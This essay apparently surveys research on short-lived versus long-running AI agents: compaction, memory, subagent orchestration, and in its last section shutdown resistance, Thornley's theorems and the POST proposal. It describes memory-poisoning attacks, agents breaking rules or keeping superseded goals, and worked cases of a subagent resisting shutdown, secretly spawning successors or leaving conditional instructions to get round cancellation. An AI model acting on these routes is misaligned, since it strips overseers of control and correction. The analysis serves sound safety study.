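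Compaction raised the violation rate most for an organization's own rules, such as a spending limit, where it rose by 50 percentage points. The rate rose by only 6 points for prohibitions on actions such as deleting a production database, which models often refuse to do anyway. The rounding rule in the billing project is one of the organization's own rules, so it is vulnerable. Violations increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

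Chen made the summaries deliberately short, so these rates are probably higher than a careful developer would see. In a separate test, allowing 300 words instead of 15 reduced violations from 28% to 7%. Having the harness copy the rule word for word into the context after every compaction took only about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. A long-running agent can use this fix without being restarted, and a short-lived one may need something similar in its handoff.

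Bad summaries can also waste work. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which mismatched settings made 98.3% of full summaries fail, leaving the agents with a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

### Faults that stay in memory

A memory store reduces how much the context window has to hold, but it also lets a fault outlast the instance that caused it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in routine use, without an attacker. They gave simulated assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar about 4,000 ordinary requests per office, and took a snapshot of the memory after every 200. They then gave the same 40 test requests to an assistant using each snapshot and to one with no memory.

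Memory led to violations, such as giving one patient another's details, more often as the stored history grew. The rate reached roughly 30% to 50% in designs that search widely through old material, but stayed at about 10% to 20% in a design that used only recent material. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose test requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so ordinary use would produce lower rates.

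In one example, a memory system processed two emails, one about a £15,000 severance payment and one about a £25,000 payment to a different employee, and condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which neither email supported.

Each test request ran against a fixed snapshot and carried nothing over to the next, so the assistants were already effectively short-lived. Ending each instance sooner wouldn't have prevented these violations, but limiting what it could retrieve would have prevented many of them.

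People can also plant false memories through documents that an assistant reads. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found that the most susceptible model stored them in up to 99.8% of attempts, and that agents acted on them in 60% to 89% of later, related tasks where the memory was retrieved. A new session was no protection, because the memory remained after the original document was gone from the context.

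### Agents with instructions not to stop

In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), "persistence" means insistence on finishing the task, so the benchmark doesn't test whether long-lived systems break more rules. The instructions tell the agent to finish the task, and if it stops early, the harness sends it back to work, up to six times.

The benchmark has 97 scenarios set in simulated organizations. In each, the user assigns a task and leaves, and the agent can't complete it without breaking a rule, for instance by releasing a payment that lacks a second signature. The only acceptable outcome is to stop short and report. Across twelve open models, persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated it in the request.

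Forgetting doesn't explain the increase. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. Longer runs don't explain much of it either, although the median number of tool calls rose from 22 to 41. Lee and colleagues found that in half of the cases where an agent broke the rule only under persistence, it did so before the harness had sent it back, so the initial instruction to finish was enough.

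So a forty-minute subagent could be just as vulnerable if its handoff tells it not to stop until the job is done. The rule's location made a much bigger difference than persistence did. That is a reason to state the important rules in the handoff message itself instead of referring the subagent to a document.

### Is one eight-hour run less reliable than eight short ones?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail at long tasks. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where task length means the time a skilled person would need. Success then declines as radioactive material does, with a half-life h. The chance of completing a task of length t is

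S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If the half-life is 4 hours, the agent completes half of 4-hour tasks and a quarter of 8-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 77 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to about three and a half minutes.

Splitting the 8-hour task into one-hour pieces doesn't change the chance of success in this model. Each piece succeeds 84% of the time, so the chance that all eight succeed is 0.84^8, which is still 25%. An agent that has worked for seven hours without a fatal mistake is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new agent is in its first.

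Checking the work does change the result. Suppose a single attempt at a piece succeeds with probability p, and a check catches a share c of the failed pieces, never rejects a good one, and allows one retry. Each piece then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × c × p.

| Arrangement | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| One 8-hour run, no check | 25% |
| Eight 1-hour pieces, no checks | 25% |
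| One 8-hour run, perfect check at the end, one retry | 44% |
| Eight pieces, a check that catches half the failures, one retry each | 46% |
| Eight pieces, perfect checks, one retry each | 81% |

Short pieces make checks more useful because a failure loses one hour of work instead of eight. But the instance doesn't have to end at each check. A harness could save the state of a single long-running agent every hour, test its work, and return it to the last good state if the test fails. The calculation would be the same, so the gain comes from the checks rather than the instance's short life.

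The 81% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The same model given the same unclear handoff may well repeat the mistake. If retries succeed only half as often as first attempts, the figure is only 46%, even with perfect checks.

Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate can be disputed. Mittal counted steps instead of hours and found that a constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up and then dropped sharply. In a task that required following a chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links but 13% with sixteen, where a constant failure rate would have given 76%. The share of correct steps also fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

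If the failure rate rises as a run gets older, and a new instance resets it, then splitting the task helps even without checks. For example, if an agent completes 25% of 8-hour tasks and its failure rate grows in proportion to its running time, there is an 84% chance that eight fresh one-hour runs all succeed. The failure rate could instead fall during a run, perhaps because the agent learns its way around the code, and splitting would then hurt. If the agent has the same 25% success rate on 8-hour tasks but its accumulated risk grows with the square root of time, the chance that all eight fresh runs succeed is only 2%.

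The falling accuracy Mittal reports doesn't show which case is more realistic. In these tasks, one wrong balance can make the later ones wrong, so accuracy can fall even if the model still works as well as it did at the start. A fresh instance that inherited the wrong balance would get the later ones wrong too.

### What it costs to reread the history

Short runs have a clearer advantage in how much text the model must read. Because the client sends the whole context again at every step, the total it reads grows much faster than the history. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, or 5.05 million in all. Ten separate ten-step runs read 0.55 million in total.

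Each short run also needs a briefing, which the model rereads at every step. A 2,000-token briefing in each run adds 200,000 tokens, bringing the total to 750,000. The short runs lose their advantage only when briefings reach 45,000 tokens.

Caching narrows the gap. A provider can temporarily store the results of processing the beginning of a context and reuse them at the next step, as long as that text hasn't changed. The model then processes only the new text in full, though using the stored results still takes memory and computing time. Suppose a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. The single run would then cost as much as 595,000 new tokens, and the ten short runs with their briefings would cost as much as 183,000. The single run would be about three times as expensive, down from almost seven times without caching.

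A cache also loses much of its value when compaction rewrites the early part of the context. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) notes that caches often don't last between sessions because providers need the space.

External memory reduces how much an agent has to read, but the memory itself takes processing and storage. Omri and colleagues examined ten memory systems, some of which use a model to condense the history into short facts. Later questions then take much less processing to answer, but building the store can take orders of magnitude more than simply indexing the old text. The extra processing is worthwhile only if the system consults the store often enough. Many of the systems also do little or no pruning, so the store keeps growing whether it serves one agent or many short-lived ones.

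### How much gets lost in handoffs

Splitting a job creates handoffs, and small losses compound when each instance briefs the next. If each handoff loses 2% of the items, about 67% of them remain after 20 handoffs (0.98^20). If 20 copies are instead each briefed directly from one master record, each copy gets 98% of the items.

A master record is clearly better, but it doesn't guarantee that every copy gets the same rules. If each copy misses a different 2% of the record, the chance that a particular rule reaches all 20 is again only 67%. That may not matter for background information, but it does for a rule that every module must follow, such as the one about rounding. Omissions are easier to fix with a master record, because the harness can compare each briefing with the original. At the end of a chain, the original may no longer be available.

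### Is accumulated state harder to correct?

A more general worry is that lasting systems become harder to correct as they accumulate state. A mistake starts in one place, but as a project goes on, other notes and decisions come to depend on it, and correcting the original leaves those unchanged. In the severance example, deleting both emails would not delete the range that the memory system derived from them.

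There is some evidence of this within a single context. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. In a related test, models that took over another agent's run returned to the right goal less reliably when that agent had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal than when it had spent 16.

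Stored text is relatively easy to correct, however, because developers can search it, keep earlier versions, and restore one from before the mistake. Old state also contains corrections, such as a note that late fees and taxes round in different directions, which a project that wiped its memory every night would have to rediscover. A new run that reads the latest notes inherits the error, while one that starts from last week's version avoids it but loses everything useful the system has learned since. Neither can undo what the system has already done outside its own files. If the insurance firm discovers the rounding mistake after a month of billing, it can restore the code in a minute, but its customers will already have the wrong bills.

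## Do agents that spawn other agents work better, and at what price?

In Xia and colleagues' tests, search agents that delegated searches to subagents answered more questions correctly, but Qwen3.5 made more than twice as many tool calls. In other comparisons, groups of agents scored anywhere from nearly double a single agent's score to 70% lower. Much of this variation comes from the type of task and whether the group could use more resources than the single agent.

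### One spawn cycle

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that spawns, or starts, subagents to answer research questions. A user might ask it for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The system then goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator thinks about the question and saves a plan to a memory store.
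2. It divides the question and writes a brief for each part. A good brief gives an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.
3. Three to five subagents start at once, each with a fresh context.
4. Each subagent searches, judges what it finds, searches again and returns its findings.
5. The orchestrator combines the findings and either starts more subagents or stops. Another agent then adds the citations.

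*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, describes a new subagent by the role, model, tools and local context that the orchestrator chooses for it. In Anthropic's system, as of June 2025, the orchestrator made these choices and then waited for the whole group of subagents to finish. It couldn't redirect one that had misunderstood.

Subagents often misunderstood short briefs. When told to research "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

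The orchestrator sees only its subagents' reports, not the rest of their work. If five subagents each read 100,000 tokens and return 1,000, the orchestrator's context grows by 5,000 tokens instead of 500,000. But if one subagent opened the right page, dismissed it as out of date and used a worse source, its report may mention only the worse source. The orchestrator can't distinguish that report from one based on a careful search unless it repeats some of the work.

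### A gain that comes partly from spending more

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The group did especially well on questions with many independent parts. For example, when asked to identify board members, the group found them, while the single agent failed after a slow series of searches.

The group also used more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so adding subagents nearly quadruples the total. If that increase and the gain in score applied to the same questions, each point of score would take about twice as many tokens. This is only a rough estimate, because the two were measured separately. Sonnet tokens also cost less than Opus tokens. But Anthropic found that the number of tokens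 used explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It thinks multi-agent systems succeed mainly because they can use enough tokens on a problem.

Some of that spending was waste. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and their agents distracted one another with updates. Anthropic then added rules about effort to the orchestrator's instructions. A simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison should take two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research should take perhaps more than ten subagents.

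### Training a model to delegate

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model to decide when to delegate. In the method that *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes, only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents run on fixed versions of the model from partway through training. Moonshot kept them fixed because a wrong final answer doesn't reveal which subagent made the mistake, and a right one doesn't prove that they all did well. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

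r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because it can otherwise do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But this reward also encourages it to start subagents with no real work to do, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only r_perf.

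Moonshot also limits the number of *critical steps*, which measure how long a user has to wait. Each stage of a run counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub).

If an orchestrator takes one step to start ten subagents, and each takes 20 steps, the stage has 21 critical steps, although the system takes 201 steps in total. Adding subagents reduces the number of critical steps only if it shortens the longest branch. Critical steps are a good measure for someone waiting for an answer, but the token bill covers all 201 steps.

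On WideSearch, which involves gathering many facts from many sources, the trained swarm reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored 79.0%, compared with the single agent's 72.7%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot reports swarms of up to 100 subagents for K2.5 and up to 300 for the later K2.6.

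On BrowseComp, a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6% and the swarm scored 78.4%. A single agent whose harness discarded its accumulated history scored 74.9%, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement without any subagents. A long-running agent can therefore get much of the benefit of delegation just by keeping its context short. The swarm still scored a little higher and took far fewer critical steps.

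### Comparing arrangements on the same budget

To find out whether the arrangement itself helps, researchers have to stop the group from simply spending more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using nine models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of group:

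- independent agents, whose answers the system joined together without checking them;
- a centralized group, in which an orchestrator directed the others;
- a decentralized group, in which the agents debated among themselves;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some debate.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so each agent in a group could do less reasoning than an agent working alone. The table compares the single agent's results with the centralized group's, averaged over the models.

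| Type of task | Single agent's success | Success with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Planning in a Minecraft setting | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |

Across all benchmarks and all four kinds of group, the average change was −0.3%. The centralized group averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent, and achieved about a third as much success per token.

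Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The orchestrator fit this rule on the three benchmarks above 45%, where it gained nothing, but the debating agents did not, raising success on office tasks from 63% to 66%. Below 45%, the orchestrator had one large gain, one tie and one clear loss, so a weak single agent is not enough reason to add more. With only six benchmarks, Kim and colleagues treat the interaction behind the rule as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect. On the software and command-line benchmarks, each combination had only 20 tasks and a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the small loss on fixing software may be noise.

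Results for groups look better in a later test with newer models. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested agents on 233 tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface. A planner with parallel workers succeeded on 46.4%, while the best single agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 33.5% and used more than twice as many tokens. But the workers ran on a different model, Seed-1.8. Among runs with matched outcomes, the group used more tokens than a single Seed-1.8 agent and did not consistently take fewer steps. Much of the group's apparent advantage in tokens therefore comes from the choice of model.

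A modest number of agents seems to work best, at least when they have to coordinate closely. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents building an application, although total token use rose with every increase in team size. Moonshot can use far more subagents because they communicate only with the orchestrator.

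### Why tightly linked work suffers

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third assesses a firm's operations, and none needs the others' findings until the orchestrator combines them.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralized group assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, even though every agent could already see the inventory. The group used much of its budget on messages about this three-step task.

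Kim and colleagues assigned a group of agents to every task, whereas Moonshot's orchestrator can choose not to delegate. A sensible orchestrator with that choice would have made the wall itself. The heavy losses on planning therefore show the effect of splitting work that should not be split, and an orchestrator with good judgment might avoid most of them.

Larger jobs have a different problem, which is that pieces worth delegating can still depend on one another. A single agent has its earlier decisions in one context, but separate agents have only their briefs and messages, and they fill the gaps with assumptions. In the billing project, the subagent writing the late-fee module might store amounts in cents while the one writing the invoice module expects dollars. Both modules would pass their own tests, but the finished program would charge $500 for a $5 late fee. Twenty modules make 190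 pairs, and any pair could have a similar mismatch. The orchestrator can compare only the assumptions that the subagents report.

Anthropic similarly warned in 2025 that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. It added that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

Groups of agents can also pass on unchecked mistakes. Average success was 46.6% with a single agent, 37.0% with independent agents, and 46.3% with an orchestrator, which could compare the agents' answers before combining them. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a chain of agents produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

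Kim and colleagues' best-known figures on this subject are that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and a centralized group 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the runs' token records. They can't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

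*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. It sorts the failures into 14 types, known together as MAST. Common ones were repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task was complete (12.4%) and disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%). A single agent can make all of these mistakes, and the collection has no single-agent runs for comparison, so it doesn't show how many failures came from using several agents. Most of the runs used GPT-4-era models, so the failure rates are out of date.

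The study does show that changing how agents are organized can improve results without changing the model. In ChatDev, one of the seven systems, agents play roles in a software company. The agent playing the product chief could end a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in success.

Separate contexts change which failures occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the failures of agents that have private information and work for different people or organizations. It leaves out three MAST failures (losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps) because they require a shared process. Other failures get worse, such as distorting the scope of a task while delegating it, and some are new, such as never discovering that another agent has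 a useful ability. Repetition may only have changed form, though, since Anthropic's subagents each had a clean context and still repeated one another's searches.

### The orchestrator keeps running

As in the billing project, the orchestrator has to run for the whole job. It must keep track of how it divided the work, which reports have arrived, where they conflict and what is left to do, and all of this builds up in its context. Anthropic's orchestrator saves its plan at the start because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan.

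Developers can spread this load over several levels of orchestrators. Suppose a project has 400 modules and each report is 500 tokens long. A single orchestrator would collect 200,000 tokens of reports, enough to reach Anthropic's limit. With twenty middle orchestrators, each responsible for twenty modules, no orchestrator would read more than about 10,000 tokens.

The orchestrator at the top would then be working from summaries of summaries. Under a single orchestrator, a discovery about rounding takes two handoffs to get from one subagent to another. With nesting, it takes four if the subagents are in different branches, and it can be lost at any of them. Nesting also doesn't shorten the top orchestrator's run, which still lasts until the project ends.

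An orchestrator that keeps its plan in a file can itself be short-lived. Anthropic describes agents that summarize each finished phase, store the essential information outside their context, and hand over to fresh subagents when they near the context limit. Subagents can also save complete results as files and send the orchestrator only a reference. The orchestrator then has fewer chances to distort the results, because it doesn't have to restate them, and a later instance can open the originals.

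No single instance then has to run for longer than one round of planning. But the plan now persists between rounds instead of the orchestrator, and if it lists an untested module as finished, every later orchestrator that relies on it will skip the tests.

Running the wider system continuously creates its own problems. When an agent hits an error, Anthropic resumes it from that point, because starting again is expensive and frustrating for users. Some agents are always in the middle of a task, so Anthropic can't move them all to new software at once. It runs the old and new versions side by side and shifts traffic gradually, which is necessary even if most of the subagents finish within minutes.

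### When spawning lowers the total cost

Spawning is most likely to save tokens when a piece of work needs a lot of reading, produces a short result, and can stay separate from the rest. The orchestrator then rereads only the result of that work at each later step. But spawning should be compared with a well-managed single agent. If the harness can safely delete what the agent has read once the agent has its answer, much of the saving disappears, as the BrowseComp scores suggest.

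Splitting work among subagents can also be worth the extra tokens if time matters more than money. Moonshot's swarm was several times faster on wide searches, and Anthropic says running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. The advantage shrinks if one slow subagent holds up the others.

Kim and colleagues found that, in centralized groups searching the web, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one. This held for all three companies' models. Anthropic used cheaper subagents when it put Sonnet under Opus. If the subagents do most of the difficult work, though, a developer may save more by using a cheaper model for the orchestrator instead.

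For tightly linked work, spawning mostly replaces the burden of a long context with the work of coordinating agents. The system needs more briefs and checks, and it has to reconcile decisions that a single agent would have made once. The billing project mixes both kinds of work. One agent could first settle the shared rules and data formats, including rounding, and write them down. Subagents could then rewrite the modules in parallel, and a single agent could test the finished program. That would probably take less work than having twenty subagents each decide how to store an amount of money.

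## Does a short life remove the reason to resist shutdown?

An agent may have a reason to stop people from turning it off. The usual argument for this depends on what the agent is trying to achieve and what would happen without it, not on how long it runs. A subagent due to end in forty minutes could therefore have such a reason, even though it seems to have very little at stake.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

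*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different final goals give agents some of the same intermediate goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in two papers in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, develops the idea into a general thesis, with self-preservation as the first example. Applied to shutdown, the argument has five steps:

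1. The agent has a goal that extends some way into the future.
2. If the agent is still running later, it can do things that make success more likely.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival.
4. A sufficiently intelligent agent will probably recognize this reason and act on it.
5. Shutdown would end its run, so the agent will probably try to avoid shutdown.

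Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. An agent could likewise avoid shutdown without anything like a fear of death. If its only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, it has to keep running to finish the count.

The first step is about how far ahead the goal extends, which can be much further than the agent's own run. Copies matter at the second step, which compares what happens with the agent and without it. The sand counter has a reason to keep running if nobody else would count the sand. Most of that reason disappears if another instance would continue the count.

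### Survival as continuity of goals

Bostrom makes a similar qualification. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. He considers this more fundamental than its reason to survive, especially for software, because a program that can move between machines or copy itself exactly needn't care much about any particular running version.

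Advanced agents might also exchange memories and skills, until a population of them resembled a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. Bostrom suggests that, for some purposes, it would make more sense to tell these processes apart by their final goals, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. Keeping the same goals would then be a key part of survival.

The billing project already works a bit like this, since the work continued after subagent seven ended. If the subagent's goal was for the firm to get its program, the subagent lost nothing it had a reason to protect.

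The same reasoning gives an agent grounds to resist other kinds of intervention. Retraining the model to pursue a different goal may not interrupt a single run, but it stops later instances from continuing to pursue the original goal. An agent could therefore accept the end of every instance and still try to prevent retraining, so the fact that instances don't resist being ended doesn't prove that developers can correct the system.

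Bostrom's argument about preserving goals applies only to final goals, because an intelligent agent routinely changes its subgoals when it learns something new. If subagent seven is rewriting the late-fee module only because the firm wants it rewritten, the subagent has no reason to continue once the firm changes its mind.

### Three kinds of goal

When an instance is about to end, its reasons to resist or accept shutdown depend largely on whether its goal is about its own run, completing a task, or the world at large.

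Suppose a subagent's goal is to pass as many tests as it can during its own run. Nothing that happens afterwards counts, so it has no reason to leave notes, start a successor or protect the project. But if it can influence when its run ends, it has a reason to extend it, and a replacement wouldn't serve the goal because tests that a copy passes don't count. A goal about the instance's own run, the kind that makes short-lived agents look safe, can therefore produce the strongest motive to protect that particular instance. The motive disappears if the subagent can't change when its run ends, or if the goal has its own deadline, such as passing as many tests as possible by 10:40.

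If a subagent's goal is a finished module, it doesn't matter which instance finishes it. Shutting the subagent down early hurts that goal only if its replacement would do worse. Once the module is finished, the subagent has no further reason to run.

A goal about the wider world, such as keeping the firm's customers correctly billed, is never finished. An instance with this goal has a reason to spend its last minutes helping its successors, perhaps by leaving them instructions or securing access to more computers. If they share its goal, ending its own run does the goal much less harm than people stopping all of them.

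| Goal | If a fresh copy takes over | If the firm cancels the project |
|---|---|---|
| Pass as many tests as possible in this run | Loses whatever it could have added by running longer | Loses the same amount |
| Get the module finished | Loses only what the change of instance costs | Loses the whole task |
| Keep customers correctly billed | Loses only what the change of instance costs | Loses the project's contribution, and may look for another way |

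Limiting a run to forty minutes doesn't determine whether the instance's goals end with the run, because some of its dispositions come from the weights. A developer who wants goals that end with the run has to design or train for them as well as set a time limit.

### How much would resisting gain?

Suppose subagent seven's only goal is to get its module finished. If it resists shutdown and keeps working, the module has a 0.90 chance of being finished. If it complies, the chance is 0.85 if a fresh copy takes over and 0 if the firm cancels the project.

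A subagent gains 0.05 by resisting shutdown when a copy would take over and 0.90, 18 times as much, when the project would end. Being replaceable weakens its motive to protect itself but not its motive to protect the project.

Better handoffs would reduce the first figure. If the copy had a 0.89 chance of success, resisting would gain only 0.01. If a less cluttered context gave the copy a 0.92 chance, higher than the original's, the subagent would have a reason to end early.

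The subagent may not know which kind of shutdown it faces. If it thinks there is a probability r that the firm is cancelling the project, the expected gain from resisting is

0.90 − 0.85 × (1 − r) = 0.05 + 0.85r.

Even a 10% chance of cancellation raises the gain from 0.05 to 0.135. Telling the subagent that a copy will take over would reduce its motive to resist only if it has reason to believe this.

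The threat of punishment also works much better when a copy is ready to take over. Suppose the firm catches resistance with probability q and then cancels the project. Resisting then succeeds with probability 0.90 × (1 − q). If a copy would otherwise take over, the subagent does better by complying whenever q is above about 5.6%. If the firm is going to cancel the project anyway, complying has no chance of success, so resisting is worthwhile if there is any chance of not being caught.

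It also doesn't have to keep running to protect the project. Before it ends, it could mark the cancelled module as open in a shared task file or ask the harness to start another instance. Either would take a few seconds, so a forty-minute limit would hardly prevent it.

### Thornley's theorems

Under some conditions, any gain, even one as small as 0.05, is enough for an agent to resist shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines which agents would interfere with a shutdown button. Ideally, an agent would shut down when somebody presses the button, would not try to prevent or cause the button press, and would otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this combination is difficult to achieve.

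In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely, and none of these options costs it anything. The theorem has six conditions. Four require fairly orderly preferences:

- If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
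- It doesn't mind a shift of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.

The agent must also think at least one step ahead, and it must not care whether it has tried to tamper with the button, apart from the consequences. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which somebody presses it.

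The 0.05 gain would therefore be enough for subagent seven to resist if it met these conditions and resisting had no downside. Having a copy ready helps only if resisting has some downside or the subagent has another reason not to resist.

Thornley's Second Theorem shows why it is hard to make an agent indifferent to shutdown if its preferences are *complete*. Such an agent either prefers one of two options or ranks them exactly equal, and any improvement to one of two equally ranked options breaks the tie. Suppose an agent always prefers discovering more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, and could discover anywhere from 0 to 5 facts in a short run or a long one. This makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, of which at most 6 can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one of the two runs and may try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed.

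The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will also make sacrifices to control whether they are shut down. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and places no value on a day without discoveries. It will then give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. Developers could train a less patient agent, but it would be less useful.

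A short run doesn't make an agent impatient. Subagent seven, for example, could run for only forty minutes and still give up some of that time for the sake of next year's bills.

### Agents that have no preference about the length of a run

As a remedy, Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, specifically Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A *trajectory* is roughly one possible life of an agent, the sequence of situations and actions until it shuts down. A POST agent prefers rewriting five modules to rewriting four if both runs last one day. It has no preference between any one-day run and any two-day run, however much more it would achieve in the longer one.

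Adding another module to one side doesn't create a preference, as it would if the two options were tied. If a POST agent could choose between a one-day and a two-day run, it would choose at random. In most real decisions, though, there is some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one whatever the agent does. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent would never give anything up just to change those chances.

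Suppose an agent can either comply with shutdown or spend an hour blocking the button. If it blocks the button, it will complete one fewer module that day but be much more likely to run for a second day.

| | If it stops after one day | If it stops after two days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 modules (90% likely) | 6 modules (10% likely) | 3.3 |
| Block the button | 2 modules (10% likely) | 5 modules (90% likely) | 4.7 |

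An agent that maximizes the average number of modules would block the button. A POST agent compares the options separately for each run length. Complying gives 3 modules instead of 2 in a one-day run, and 6 instead of 5 in a two-day run, so this agent complies.

This proposal is attractive because developers don't first have to give the agent the right goals. Even an agent that cared only about paperclips would let people turn it off, as long as resisting used up resources it could have used to make paperclips.

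### Does this cover an agent that can leave successors?

Thornley points out that the shutdown problem he addresses is narrower than *corrigibility* as earlier researchers defined it. A corrigible agent accepts correction and does not undermine it, and their definition requires the agent to maintain this disposition as it creates new subagents. An agent that lets people turn it off may still not meet that definition.

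POST has the same gap, because the length of a trajectory is the time until this particular agent shuts down. Suppose subagent seven will shut down at minute forty whatever it does, and the firm has cancelled the project. The subagent can shut down without doing anything more, or first start a successor that will secretly finish the module. Both trajectories last forty minutes, so POST allows it to prefer the one with the successor, and it will if its goal is a finished module.

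Thornley replies that an exact copy of a POST agent would also be a POST agent, so people could turn off the copy too. To create a successor that resisted, the agent would have to remove POST from the copy without damaging its abilities, which would probably require separate training. People could also watch for that more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

That is a good answer for an agent that copies its own weights. It is less convincing for an orchestrator, which can often start a subagent on a different model with a single request, and that model may not have been trained to satisfy POST. Even a series of exact copies could be hard to stop if each one started another before complying with shutdown. People would have to stop the harness, or turn off copies faster than new ones appeared.

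Thornley also concedes that a POST agent can sometimes gain by arranging in advance for another machine to resist shutdown on its behalf only when things are going well. A larger share of the long runs would then be successful. The agent cares how well a long run goes, though not how likely one is, so the arrangement can appeal to it. He expects the effort of building such a machine to deter the agent in most cases. But a language-model agent might be able to do something similar with almost no effort by leaving one conditional instruction in a file.

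Developers could instead measure a trajectory by when the whole project stops, so that the agent also had no preference about when that happens. They would then have to specify in advance which later instances belong to the project, which would be difficult. For example, an instance that happens to read the agent's notes a month later might count.

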